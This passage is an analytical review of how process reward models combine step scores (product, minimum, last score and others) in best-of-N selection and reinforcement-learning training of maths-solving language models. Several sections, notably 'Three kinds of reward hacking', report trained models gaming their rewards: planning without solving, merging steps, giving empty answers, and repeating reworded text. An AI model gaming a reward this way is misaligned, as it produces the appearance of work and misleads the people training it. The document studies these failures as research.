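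Much of the product's lead over the last score in that second test comes from one of the seven problem sets, the science and mathematics questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. One PRM's accuracy on these questions was 83.4% with the product and 67.1% with the last score. This difference accounts for most of the 2.8-point gap between its two averages. Without this set, the product beats the last score for five of the 11 PRMs instead of eight. The paper doesn't explain why the rules differ so much on these questions.

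With the smaller model's solutions, the gap between a PRM's best and worst rules was typically about one point. The exceptions were two EurusPRM models, for which the minimum beat the last score by about four points. Their training uses the implicit method, in which the step scores add up to the solution's score. The last score may do badly for these models because it measures only what the final step adds.

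Zhang and colleagues trained their final PRMs only on solutions where the sampled labels and a model judge agreed on the location of the error. This filter should bring the labels closer to correctness, and the product did work best on the smaller model's solutions. With those solutions, their 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6% with the product, 67.1% with the minimum and 66.1% with the last score. The vote reached 66.2%, so here the PRM beats using no grader with the product or the minimum, but not with the last score.

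### When the lowest score is the last one

Under the minimum rule, a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, which is often the last. In the same best-of-8 tests, the final step scored lowest in 9.1% to 54.6% of solutions, depending on which of the 11 PRMs was used, and in more than 40% for four of them. If all steps were equally likely to score lowest, the share would be 10% for ten-step solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that some PRMs have shifted from scoring the process to scoring the outcome. When the last step scores lowest, the minimum rule gives the same result as using the last step's score alone, so it works as an outcome score.

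A high share doesn't prove this by itself. If a PRM accurately scores whether everything *so far* is correct, its scores never rise, so the last one would be the lowest in every solution even if the PRM checked each step carefully. The share also poorly predicts which rule works best. It was highest for one of the EurusPRM models, where the minimum beat the last score by 3.7 points, and only 9.8% for the Qwen model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, where the last score did best.

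### Correcting for the problem's difficulty

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts sampled labels for how often the sampling model solves the problem, so they don't produce pure value scores. Suppose the model solves a problem 40% of the time. After a correct but routine first step, about 40% of its completions will be right, so the ordinary soft label is 0.4. *SCAN* divides this by the model's overall success rate, with a cap of 1, so the label becomes 1. The division applies near the first apparent error, and earlier steps that look sound get a 1.

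The adjusted label reflects whether the step has made success less likely than it was at the start, which is closer to whether the step is correct. The minimum should therefore do better with these labels than with ordinary sampled ones. Ding and colleagues compared the minimum with the last score for two PRMs, again choosing from eight solutions by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the first PRM on 101,000 solutions and the second on 197,000 from a wider mix of models.

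They also tried weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions reach the answer 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one solution reaches 15 with a score of 0.9, weighted voting picks 12 because its total is 1.3.

| PRM | Minimum | Minimum, voting | Last | Last, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 solutions | 69.1 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
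| 197,000 solutions | 70.1 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

The larger PRM did 1.2 points better with the minimum than with the last score, although its labels came from sampling. The smaller PRM used the same adjustment but showed no such advantage, so the adjustment can't fully explain the difference. Most of the larger PRM's gap comes from one of the four problem sets, OlympiadBench, where the minimum got 47.7% and the last score got 44.2%.

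Combining PRM scores with a vote helped by at most 0.4 points. Lightman and colleagues had also found no noticeable benefit from doing this. A majority vote without any grader scored 68.7% on the problems in the *SCAN* test, so choosing answers by the larger PRM's last score was barely better than not using a PRM.

### Five rules for problems with images

In *Grounding the Score* (March 2026), Wang and colleagues also compared their geometric mean with four other rules. For each problem, their PRM chose one of eight solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images. A single solution from that model was right 32.8% of the time.

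| Rule | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the step scores | 41.7 |
| Position of the first wrong step, as a share of the solution's length | 41.3 |
| Share of steps judged correct | 41.0 |
| Streak score, which rewards unbroken runs of correct steps | 40.7 |
| Average with more weight on later steps | 39.5 |

The geometric mean came first on all five problem sets, though its lead over the first-error rule was at most 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of reranking doesn't depend much on the rule. The comparison did not include the plain product, the minimum or the last score, so it doesn't show which of those three is best.

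The weakest rule gives the first step a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on. In a ten-step solution, the first step has under 2% of the weight and the last has 18%. The paper suggests that this rule lowers a solution's score too much for a single minor error. That may be true of late errors, but an early error barely lowers the score. In problems with images, solutions often go wrong by misreading the picture. If this happens at step 1, all the later steps may be correct deductions from a false premise, and the rule would then give a wrong solution a high score.

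### Do longer solutions defeat every rule?

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) question whether step scores should be combined at all. They trained ORMs and PRMs on the same base models and compared them in mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test that covers 14 fields, including law and health. In mathematics, an ordinary PRM beat an ordinary ORM. Across the 14 fields, the two were about equal, and the best grader was an ORM that writes out a check of the whole solution before giving its verdict. A PRM that writes out a check of each step did worst.

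Their explanation is that errors in step scores build up with length. Suppose each score ŝₜ misses the true probability sₜ by a small random factor. The logarithm of the product then has an error of

Δ = (ln ŝ₁ − ln s₁) + … + (ln ŝₙ − ln sₙ).

If each term has a variance of at least σ², and the errors of different steps cancel only to a limited extent, measured by γ, then the average of Δ² is at least (σ² − 2γ)n, which grows in proportion to the number of steps n. If the errors are independent and typically 5% per step, the product of ten scores is typically off by a factor of about 1.17, and the product of a hundred by about 1.65. Random errors partly cancel, unlike the bias of a PRM that scores every step too low, so the typical error in the logarithm grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

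The corresponding theorem for ORMs gives an error limit that doesn't depend on length, but it assumes that the ORM's noise doesn't grow with length, and much of the contrast between the two theorems comes from that assumption. The PRM theorem also assumes that if the final step is right, all earlier steps were right. In the mathematics data that Lee and colleagues used for testing, 15.3% of solutions reached the right answer despite a wrong step. The PRM theorem is also about the product, whereas the experiments with the ordinary PRM used the minimum.

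The experiments support part of the argument. As solutions in the 14 fields got longer, both kinds of PRM became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, relative to the ORMs. Lee and colleagues also correlated each grader's gain over majority voting with the average number of steps in each field:

| Grader | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM, minimum of step scores | −0.058 |
| PRM that writes out its checks | −0.608 |
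| Ordinary ORM | 0.316 |
| ORM that writes out its checks | 0.399 |

With only 14 fields, a correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and only −0.608 is that large. That correlation is for a grader that checks the steps in order, stops at the first error and gives one verdict. Its score is the probability of a "yes" rather than a combination of separate step scores.

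It was also trained on less data than the corresponding ORM, about 94,000 examples compared with 172,000, because Lee and colleagues kept a written check only if its verdict on every step matched the labels. This filter removed many long solutions. For the PRM that does take the minimum, the correlation is close to zero. Its step labels came from another language model, and in a separate test this type of PRM was very sensitive to wrong labels. Bad labels could therefore explain its weak results just as well as the minimum rule does.

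Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on the same question from untrained judges. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model chose the right answer 65.3% of the time when it marked each step and picked the solution with the highest share of correct steps. When it instead compared whole solutions in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, it reached 67.6%. The same change raised a 72-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. With solutions by the larger Qwen model, comparing whole solutions still helped the first judge but hurt the second.

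### What best-of-N can't show

Best-of-N grades only the final answer, so a rule gets full credit for choosing a solution that is right by luck and none for preferring sound reasoning. As a result, a PRM that is better at finding faulty steps can do worse at best-of-N. On solutions with right answers but faulty steps, Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time and one trained on sampled labels found it 22.2% of the time, yet the second did slightly better at best-of-8. Best-of-N may be misleading about rules too, because if the last score wins by tracking the final answer, that doesn't show it is good for checking the steps.

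Best-of-N also does little to exploit errors in the scores. A larger N exploits them more, since the highest score among 1,860 solutions is more likely to be mistakenly high than the highest among eight. Lightman and colleagues saw this on the easiest fifth of their problems, where the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, while the PRM's held up. But the model that wrote the solutions was not trained on the scores, so it had not learned to add empty steps or write endings that raise the score. Even a rule that rewards such tricks could therefore do well.

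## What does a model learn when it is trained on each rule?

A rule that does well at best-of-N may do badly in training, where the model can learn to exploit it.

### An early test with small models

In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the mean, product, maximum and minimum of its step scores. They included the maximum because a solution might need only one decisive step. They used PPO and gave the combined score as a single reward at the end of each solution. The model, OPT-1.3B, had 1.3 billion parameters, and the process reward model (PRM) had only 300 million.

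On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the maximum did best and the product also raised accuracy, while the mean and the minimum lowered it. On the harder MATH problems, all four rules lowered accuracy, but an outcome reward model (ORM) raised it.

This is weak evidence about the rules. The best relative gains were a third on GSM8K and just under a fifth on MATH, from a low starting point. In side experiments with the product, models trained on only one of the two problem sets solved at most 2.6% of either test. Batch sizes also varied between runs, from 126 to 160, and the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, had twice the learning rate in the mean and product runs.

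Pan and colleagues also capped rewards at 0.7. If the cap applied to the combined score, taking the maximum gave the full reward to any solution with at least one step above 0.7. Most solutions then probably received the same reward, so the method's success on GSM8K is little evidence about the value of one good step.

### How PURE trains on the minimum

The fullest case for training on the minimum comes from Jie Cheng and colleagues, whose *Stop Summation* introduces a method called PURE. They observe that researchers often rank finished solutions by the lowest step score, and they argue that training should raise the same quantity:

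maximise the average of min(r₁, …, rₙ).

The best-of-N results give the minimum no clear advantage over the product, so this analogy is only modest support. But the method also changes which steps get the credit. If w is the worst step, the return for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Under the minimum rule, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led to it. The later steps get 0, because they can't change the minimum.

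PURE leaves the ordinary code for adding up rewards alone and changes the rewards themselves:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)).

These are the terms of the soft minimum with temperature T. As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full score and the other rewards go to 0. Adding the changed rewards from step t onwards then gives the return above.

In one of PURE's training examples, the problem is to find where a complex number ends up after a rotation. The model wrote three planning steps and six solution steps. The PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong, here steps 5, 7, 8 and 9. The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas to these scores.

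| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, T = 1 | Return, T = 0.1 | Return, exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
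| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

Training on the sum makes the three planning steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, even the two that the PRM scored highly. A model can meet this objective by planning without ever solving anything. Training on the minimum makes no step in this solution more likely.

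At T = 1, the largest penalty falls on step 5, the first wrong step. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that credit depends on correctness. But they trained with T = 0.1, and at that temperature the planning gets the same −0.66 as the first mistake. PURE can still separate the two by subtracting an average taken from the other solutions to the same problem. Good planning earns credit from this comparison if it often leads to good solutions.

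### PURE's results

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, sampling eight solutions each time a problem came up. They trained their PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. They trained each model in three ways, using different rewards: PRM scores alone, checked answers alone, and PRM scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems. The figures are average percentage accuracies on five sets of competition-level problems.

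| Model | Before training | Minimum | Checked answers | Minimum, with answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The 49.3 appears to be an error, because the five scores it averages have a mean of 48.3, the same as for checked answers. Even so, the model trained without an answer key did as well as the one trained with an answer for every problem. Runs with PRM scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set.

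The model trained with mixed rewards averaged 53.3%, but most of its lead over the one trained with checked answers comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. It solved 33 of them, and the model trained with checked answers solved 24. On the other four sets, they averaged 46.0% and 45.3%. Mixed rewards also did best when used to train the other two models, beating checked answers by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than five points.

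With the ordinary sum, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had checked answers. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The minimum kept training stable for more than 200 steps, but the run on PRM scores alone began to fail around step 270. Its PRM reward rose while its share of right answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the PRM.

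### Three kinds of reward hacking

The rotation example predicts that a model trained on the sum of step rewards will plan without solving the problem. Asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one model wrote seven titled steps about which identities to use but never put in a number.

PURE splits solutions into steps at blank lines, and some models learned to leave these out and write everything as one step. One such solution misplaced the corners of a triangle and gave a length as √545 instead of 30, but the PRM treated it all as a single step. Cheng and colleagues trace this behavior to an early version of the subtracted average, which took off a fixed amount for every remaining step. Suppose that amount is 0.1 and two solutions each have changed rewards totaling 0.6. At the first step, a three-step solution keeps 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while a ten-step solution gets 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4.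 Subtracting a single average from each return, regardless of how many steps remained, solved the problem.

Some models gave empty answers to mathematics problems, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote no text at all. This was the most common outcome of training on the PRM alone. The PRM processes a solution from left to right and scores each step with no information about whether more will follow, so a harmless opening gets a high score. Cheng and colleagues blame this design, but taking the minimum also contributes to the problem. Once a solution has opened with a high-scoring line, no further step can raise its minimum, and any further step might lower it. Unlike the sum, which encourages a model to keep writing empty steps, the minimum encourages it to stop before it has done any work.

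Answer checking caused a different failure. In a run with mixed rewards and doubled PRM scores, long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct first appeared at step 361. Within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed at step 365. Counting these solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat the same content in different words, which the repetition measure couldn't detect.

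### Is the minimum what prevents the collapse?

In PURE's experiments, the minimum both stops good steps from making up for bad ones and keeps the return within the range of a single step score. Because these two changes happen together, the experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which presents the minimum as the solution to models that make up for wrong steps with a few high-scoring ones.

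A sum over many steps can easily outweigh the reward of 1 for a right answer, or the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The mean, like the minimum, stays within the range of a single score, but it still lets good steps make up for bad ones. Training on the mean could therefore show which of these two differences between the sum and the minimum matters. Cheng and colleagues didn't train on the mean or the product.

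The paper's appendix varies the temperature. At T = 0.1, the worst of the nine steps in the rotation example has 82% of the weight. At T = 1, it has only 24%, not far above the 11% it would have in a plain mean. Qwen2.5-7B still trained for 230 steps at T = 1 and reached an average of 42.8%, the same as at T = 0.01, where the rule is almost an exact minimum. Training at T = 1 should have failed early if only a true weakest-link rule could prevent the collapse. The sum runs used different Qwen models, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the limited range matters at least as much as the focus on the worst step.

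In the appendix, T = 0.1 has the best result, 45.6%. All five scores in that row match the main results for the same model trained without answers, although the temperature test was supposed to include answers. The row may have come from the wrong run, so the advantage of T = 0.1 is uncertain.

Other choices in the experiments favour the minimum. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each PURE model but tested the model trained with the sum at step 80, after it had collapsed. They also used half the learning rate for training on PRM scores alone. Neither choice could explain a fall to 30%, but both make small differences in the results table hard to interpret. The sum isn't always the worst rule, since the product did much worse than the sum in *VeriGate*'s runs without a gate.

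### The same rule with a different PRM

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reran PURE's code with the same three Qwen models and several random seeds, mainly changing the PRM. One version of the PRM was trained on the same human labels as PURE's but started from a general 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With this PRM, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the minimum step reward collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps, while the original run lasted about 270. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after several hundred steps.

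A second PRM was trained from the same base model and solutions, but without human labels. For each solution, a language model judged how plausible each step was as the location of the first error, and the PRM learned to find the most plausible locations across a whole batch of solutions. With this PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training on PRM scores alone with no sign of reward hacking, but Qwen2.5-7B still learned to exploit the PRM before training ended.

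The runs that finished also did well. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% over three test sets when trained with the unsupervised PRM and 43.2% when trained with checked answers. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.3% and 52.6%, respectively.

All these runs used the same rule, code and policy models, so taking the minimum doesn't by itself determine whether training collapses. It is still unclear why the unsupervised PRM is harder to exploit. Better error-finding doesn't explain it, since this PRM may be worse at locating errors than the best supervised ones.

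### Training on the product

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train on the product instead. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, asks when a solution first enters a wrong state, meaning a point from which it can no longer reach the right answer. Their PRM estimates h(t), the probability that this happens at step t if it hasn't happened before. By the chain rule, the probability that a solution of T steps never enters a wrong state is

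S(T) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T)).

The reward for step t is ln(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to ln S(T). Ordinary reinforcement learning code therefore trains on the product without further changes.

In the example below, steps 3 and 5 are doubtful. The last column applies PURE's exact minimum to the same rewards.

| Step | 1 − h(t) | Reward | Return, product | Return, minimum |
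|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1.73 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1.68 | −0.92 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.92 | −1.63 | −0.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

The product and the minimum both discourage step 3 and the steps before it. Only the product also discourages step 5, so a model trained on it can learn from both weak steps in one solution. A model trained on the minimum would learn nothing about step 5 until it had fixed step 3.

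The PRM learns from *Math-Shepherd*'s sampled labels. Training raises S(T) for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. For wrong answers, it also raises the probability that the first wrong state came at the labelled step. In a best-of-128 test on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 56.6% with all the step labels to 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the step rewards from the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, using ln S as the potential. Shaping guarantees only that adding these rewards to an existing reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and without checked answers there is no existing reward. The step rewards add up to the PRM's assessment of the finished solution, so a policy could still learn to write wrong solutions that the PRM rates highly.

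They compared the method with PURE by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 57,000 problems. The averages below cover six sets of test problems.

| Method | PRM scores only | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Reward Modeling (product) | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| PURE (minimum) | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |

Without checked answers, the product leads the minimum by 6.3 points. About 70% of this lead comes from eight more correct answers on two AIME competitions with 30 problems each. These small test sets are noisy: on one of them, adding checked answers lowered the product's score from 43.3% to 33.3%. The PRM's training also differs between the two rules. The comparison is good evidence that training on a product can work, but weaker evidence that the product beats the minimum.

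The run with an ordinary PRM is closer to a test of adding scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues added up its rewards in the usual way, and the policy learned to repeat itself. In one solution about an arithmetic sequence, it wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over. The reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. Training on the product didn't cause this repetition. Phrases such as "let's check" became more common, but counting them doesn't show whether the checks found any mistakes.

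### Does the minimum punish detours too much?

A low-scoring step may be a harmless detour that the model abandons on its way to a right answer. In *Step-GRPO* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues warn that taking the minimum may overemphasise such detours. If a detour scores 0.2, the whole solution scores 0.2, just as if its final calculation were wrong. They illustrate this with a single solution from MATH-500 and don't report how often it happens.

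Their alternative is a weighted average. It first adds a bonus to each score for coming early,

Qᵢ = pᵢ + 1/√(i + 1),

where pᵢ is the score and i counts from 0. Each step i then assigns a weight to every step j in proportion to e^(QᵢQⱼ/T), with T = 0.3. The rule averages these weights over all i, takes the weighted average of the scores and divides it by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps. Longer solutions therefore score less.

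The rule gives the most weight to high and early scores, so it leans towards the maximum, the opposite of a soft minimum. Suppose a solution has four steps at 0.9 and a final step at 0.1. The final step gets under 1% of the weight, and the reward is 0.438, compared with 0.440 for five steps at 0.9. If the 0.1 comes first, it still gets only about 4% of the weight. The rule barely penalises either detours or fatal errors, so a separate reward for the right answer has to catch the fatal errors.

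Li and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the minimum, the mean and the maximum, again with a separate reward for right answers. The maximum barely improved accuracy, although it did best on grade-school problems in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. The weighted average gave higher accuracy and shorter solutions than all three. But it also penalizes length, unlike the other three, so the comparison doesn't show that the minimum's treatment of detours was the problem. The experiment didn't test the product or the sum.

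### Multiplying with a limit

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses multiplication in two stages. The first stage takes problems that the model solves in fewer than half of its eight attempts and breaks each one into sub-questions with known answers. The model answers these in order before the main question, and a sub-question earns credit only if the model has answered it and all the earlier ones correctly. This is a series system in which each step is known to be right (1) or wrong (0), so the product and the minimum are the same.

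Half of the reward is the share of sub-questions that earn credit. The other half is for a right main answer, and is given only if every sub-answer is also right. Suppose the model gets only the third of four sub-questions wrong and still reaches the right main answer. The fourth sub-question earns no credit because an earlier answer is wrong, so the reward is 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25. If each right answer counted separately, the reward would be 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.5 = 0.875. Liu and colleagues removed parts of this reward one at a time and found that requiring all earlier answers to be right contributed the most.

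The second stage works on the quality of solutions that already reach the right answer. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0. For a right answer, a language model sorts the steps into useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking and wrong. The reward is then

(share of useful steps) × Φ × κ,

where κ shrinks slowly as the number of steps grows. Φ is a product with one factor, 1 − λₖrₖ, for each of the four less desirable kinds of step. Here rₖ is the share of steps of that kind, and λₖ, which is always below 1, sets how much they matter.

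Liu and colleagues rejected a sum because a solution's shortness could then make up for its poor reasoning, and an unlimited product because a single kind of bad step could bring the whole reward to 0. Keeping every λₖ below 1 prevents the latter. Suppose every λₖ is 0.5 and a ten-step solution has six useful steps, two mechanical, one redundant and one wrong. Before the length factor, its reward is 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.49. The wrong step's own factor lowers the reward by only 5%, though the step also doesn't count as useful. Multiplying the step scores themselves would cut the result by 90% if the wrong step scored 0.1.

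With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on mathematics and science problems rose from 55.8% with checked answers alone to 65.9% after the first stage. The second stage raised accuracy only to 66.4%, but it cut the average length from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. Replacing the step labels with one overall grade from the same judge gave 64.0%, and removing the four penalty factors gave 60.9%. Both are below the 65.9% reached before the second stage, so a badly designed quality reward can undo some of the earlier gains. The main tests didn't include a sum or an unlimited product, so they didn't test the reasons for rejecting those rules.

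### Product, minimum, mean and last score on one task

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*. Their model reads a programming problem and a faulty program. It has to write an input that triggers the fault and predict the output that a correct program would give. It works in stages that mainly consist of analysing the bug, designing a test and predicting the output. The PRM learned from sampled labels that agreed with a language model's judgement of each step. These are the results on 437 tasks:

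| Training signal | Tasks solved | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Each step's own score | 121 | 27.69 |
| Minimum | 117 | 26.77 |
| Product | 113 | 25.86 |
| Outcome only | 110 | 25.17 |
| Mean | 108 | 24.71 |
| Last score | 104 | 23.80 |

The minimum beat the product by four tasks, which could easily be chance. Even the gap of 17 tasks between the best and worst signals isn't large for a test of this size. No run used the sum. If every solution has the same number of steps, though, the sum and the mean rank solutions identically, so using the sum would mainly give the PRM more influence relative to the outcome reward.

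The best result came from keeping the step scores separate. Gan and colleagues add each step's score to the outcome reward, but only if the whole test succeeds, and then compare that total with those for the same step in other solutions. If two successful solutions differ only in how well they analyse the bug, only their analysis steps get different credit. This works because each step does the same job in every solution. In free-form mathematics, step 3 might state a formula in one solution and finish the calculation in another, so comparing their scores would be much less informative.

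## Which reasoning behaves like a series system?

Multiplying step scores treats a solution as a series system. Whether it is one depends on what counts as success and which steps the conclusion uses, and the step scores don't include either.

### A valid argument and a right answer

An argument is valid only if every step it uses is valid. Graders of competition proofs apply this condition strictly. Under one set of instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), language-model graders award full marks only if every step is correct and justified and no case is missing. The grader in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) is more lenient. It scores proofs out of 7 and counts 5 or more as solved, so a proof can pass with minor local defects, but not with a missing case or a gap in an essential step. By that standard a proof is still a series system, but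 only its essential steps are components.

A right final answer requires less. Two slips can cancel out, the answer may not depend on the faulty step, or the model may guess. The hand checks by Zhang and colleagues of right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gave these rates on all four problem sets:

| Problem set | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1% |
| MATH | 11.9% |
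| OlympiadBench | 27.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 43.4% |

These rates depend on what counts as faulty. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, only 66 of 996 right answers (6.6%) had very low reasoning scores. That score mainly measures how many of the standard steps a solution covers, so a solution with one wrong step could still score high.

The rates also depend on the model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models gave right answers about 16 percentage points more often than right reasoning, and another in which this gap grew with model size. In its own tests, the gap shrank for the best and largest models. The 43.4% comes from a small model, so it probably overstates the problem for the strongest current models.

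Multiplying a solution's step correctness scores can underestimate the chance of a right answer, even if every score is accurate, because flawed solutions sometimes reach the right answer too. If valid solutions always reach the right answer, the chance of a right answer is at least the chance that the solution is valid. Suppose the product of the scores is 0.40 and flawed solutions reach the right answer a fifth of the time. The chance of a right answer is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.52.

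### Which steps does the answer use?

A dependency graph shows each step as a point, with an arrow to every step that uses it. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) defines the arrows by the flow of information, which can differ from the order of writing. An error can spread along the arrows to every step downstream, but it does not affect a step that only comes later in the text.

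*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding how many integers k from −300 to 300 give the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k exactly one real solution x. The logarithms require x > 1 and k > 0. The equation becomes (x − 1)² = k, so x = 1 ± √k, and only 1 + √k is above 1. Every k from 1 to 300 therefore works, so the answer is 300.

One solution in the paper includes the false claim that there are two values of x for any k. Its later steps show that only 1 + √k is valid, and its final answer is 300. Another solution uses the same false claim to derive an answer of 0. The claim invalidates only the second answer, because the first doesn't depend on it. But if a PRM scores the claim near 0, the product of the step scores is near 0 for both solutions.

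The paper calls a solution "perfect reasoning" if it reaches the right answer and every earlier step leads to a later one. This condition tests whether steps are used but not directly whether they are true, so it can't replace a correctness score. The researchers applied it to several models and found that exploring side branches could raise the share of right answers, while the models' rates of perfect reasoning were similar.

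They also hold a model's thinking and its final write-up to different standards. A model may explore dead ends while it thinks, but the solution it presents should contain only the steps that lead to the answer, so the series condition suits the write-up much better than the thinking.

### The same four steps in five graphs

The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3. Suppose a model writes four steps about it, each correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of success depends on how the steps are connected.

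| Graph | Example | Success requires | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in which each line uses the last | The discriminant is 1; its square root is 1; one solution is (5 + 1)/2 = 3; the other is 6/3 = 2 | All four steps | 0.656 |
| Proof by cases | x² − 5x + 6 is never negative if x is an integer: two steps for x ≤ 2 and two for x ≥ 3 | All four steps | 0.656 |
| Abandoned attempt | Two steps of completing the square, then a fresh start: (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so x is 2 or 3 | The last two steps | 0.81 |
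| Two independent methods | Two steps of factorising and two steps with the quadratic formula | Either pair of steps | 0.964 |
| Search | Four guesses at one solution, each tested in the equation | Any one guess | 0.9999 |

In every row, the product of the step scores is 0.656 and the minimum is 0.9. The product is right for the calculation and the proof by cases, while the minimum isn't right for any of the five.

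The proof by cases is a series system even though neither case uses the other, because the conclusion depends on both. It can also fail without containing a wrong step. If the claim were about all real numbers, the two cases would leave out the numbers between 2 and 3, and at x = 2.5 the expression is −0.25. A missing case has no step score, so a PRM can only penalise it by giving a low score to the line stating that the proof is complete.

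Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, formally identify abandoned attempts. For each step, and for the answer, they choose a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. Steps that lead to the answer through these sets are answer-reaching, and all others are off-path. They separately measure how much the model's predictions depend on each part of the text, because a step can influence the model even when later steps don't logically depend on it. The 0.81 in the table therefore assumes that the abandoned attempt doesn't make the fresh start more likely to fail.

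The same definition works badly for redundant reasoning. If factorising and the quadratic formula are each enough to reach the answer, a smallest set of steps includes only one of them. The other method counts as off-path, even though its agreement makes the answer more trustworthy.

The 0.964 for two methods also assumes that the model can identify which one is right. If it can't, the only evidence is whether they agree. Both methods are right with probability 0.656, exactly one is right with probability 0.308, and both are wrong with probability 0.036. If two wrong methods produce the same answer one time in ten, the methods agree 66% of the time, and an answer they agree on is right 99.5% of the time. The second method is therefore mainly useful for showing when the first should be rechecked.

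A search also needs a reliable way to check each guess, and substituting the guess into the equation provides one. Small changes in the question can turn a search into a series system. To show that 1,001 is not prime, a model only needs to find one of its prime factors, 7, 11 and 13. If it tries all three and gets each division right with probability 0.9, it finds at least one factor with probability 0.999. To show that 997 is prime by trial division, it has to divide by all 11 primes up to 31 without a mistake. At the same accuracy, it does so with a probability of only 0.31.

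### Shared misconceptions

Redundancy works only if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose the model misreads the equation one time in ten and then uses the misread version in both methods. When the two methods agree, their answer is right 89.5% of the time instead of 99.5%. A third method would barely help, because it would start from the same misreading. This is a common-cause failure, like the leak that disables both pairs of brakes.

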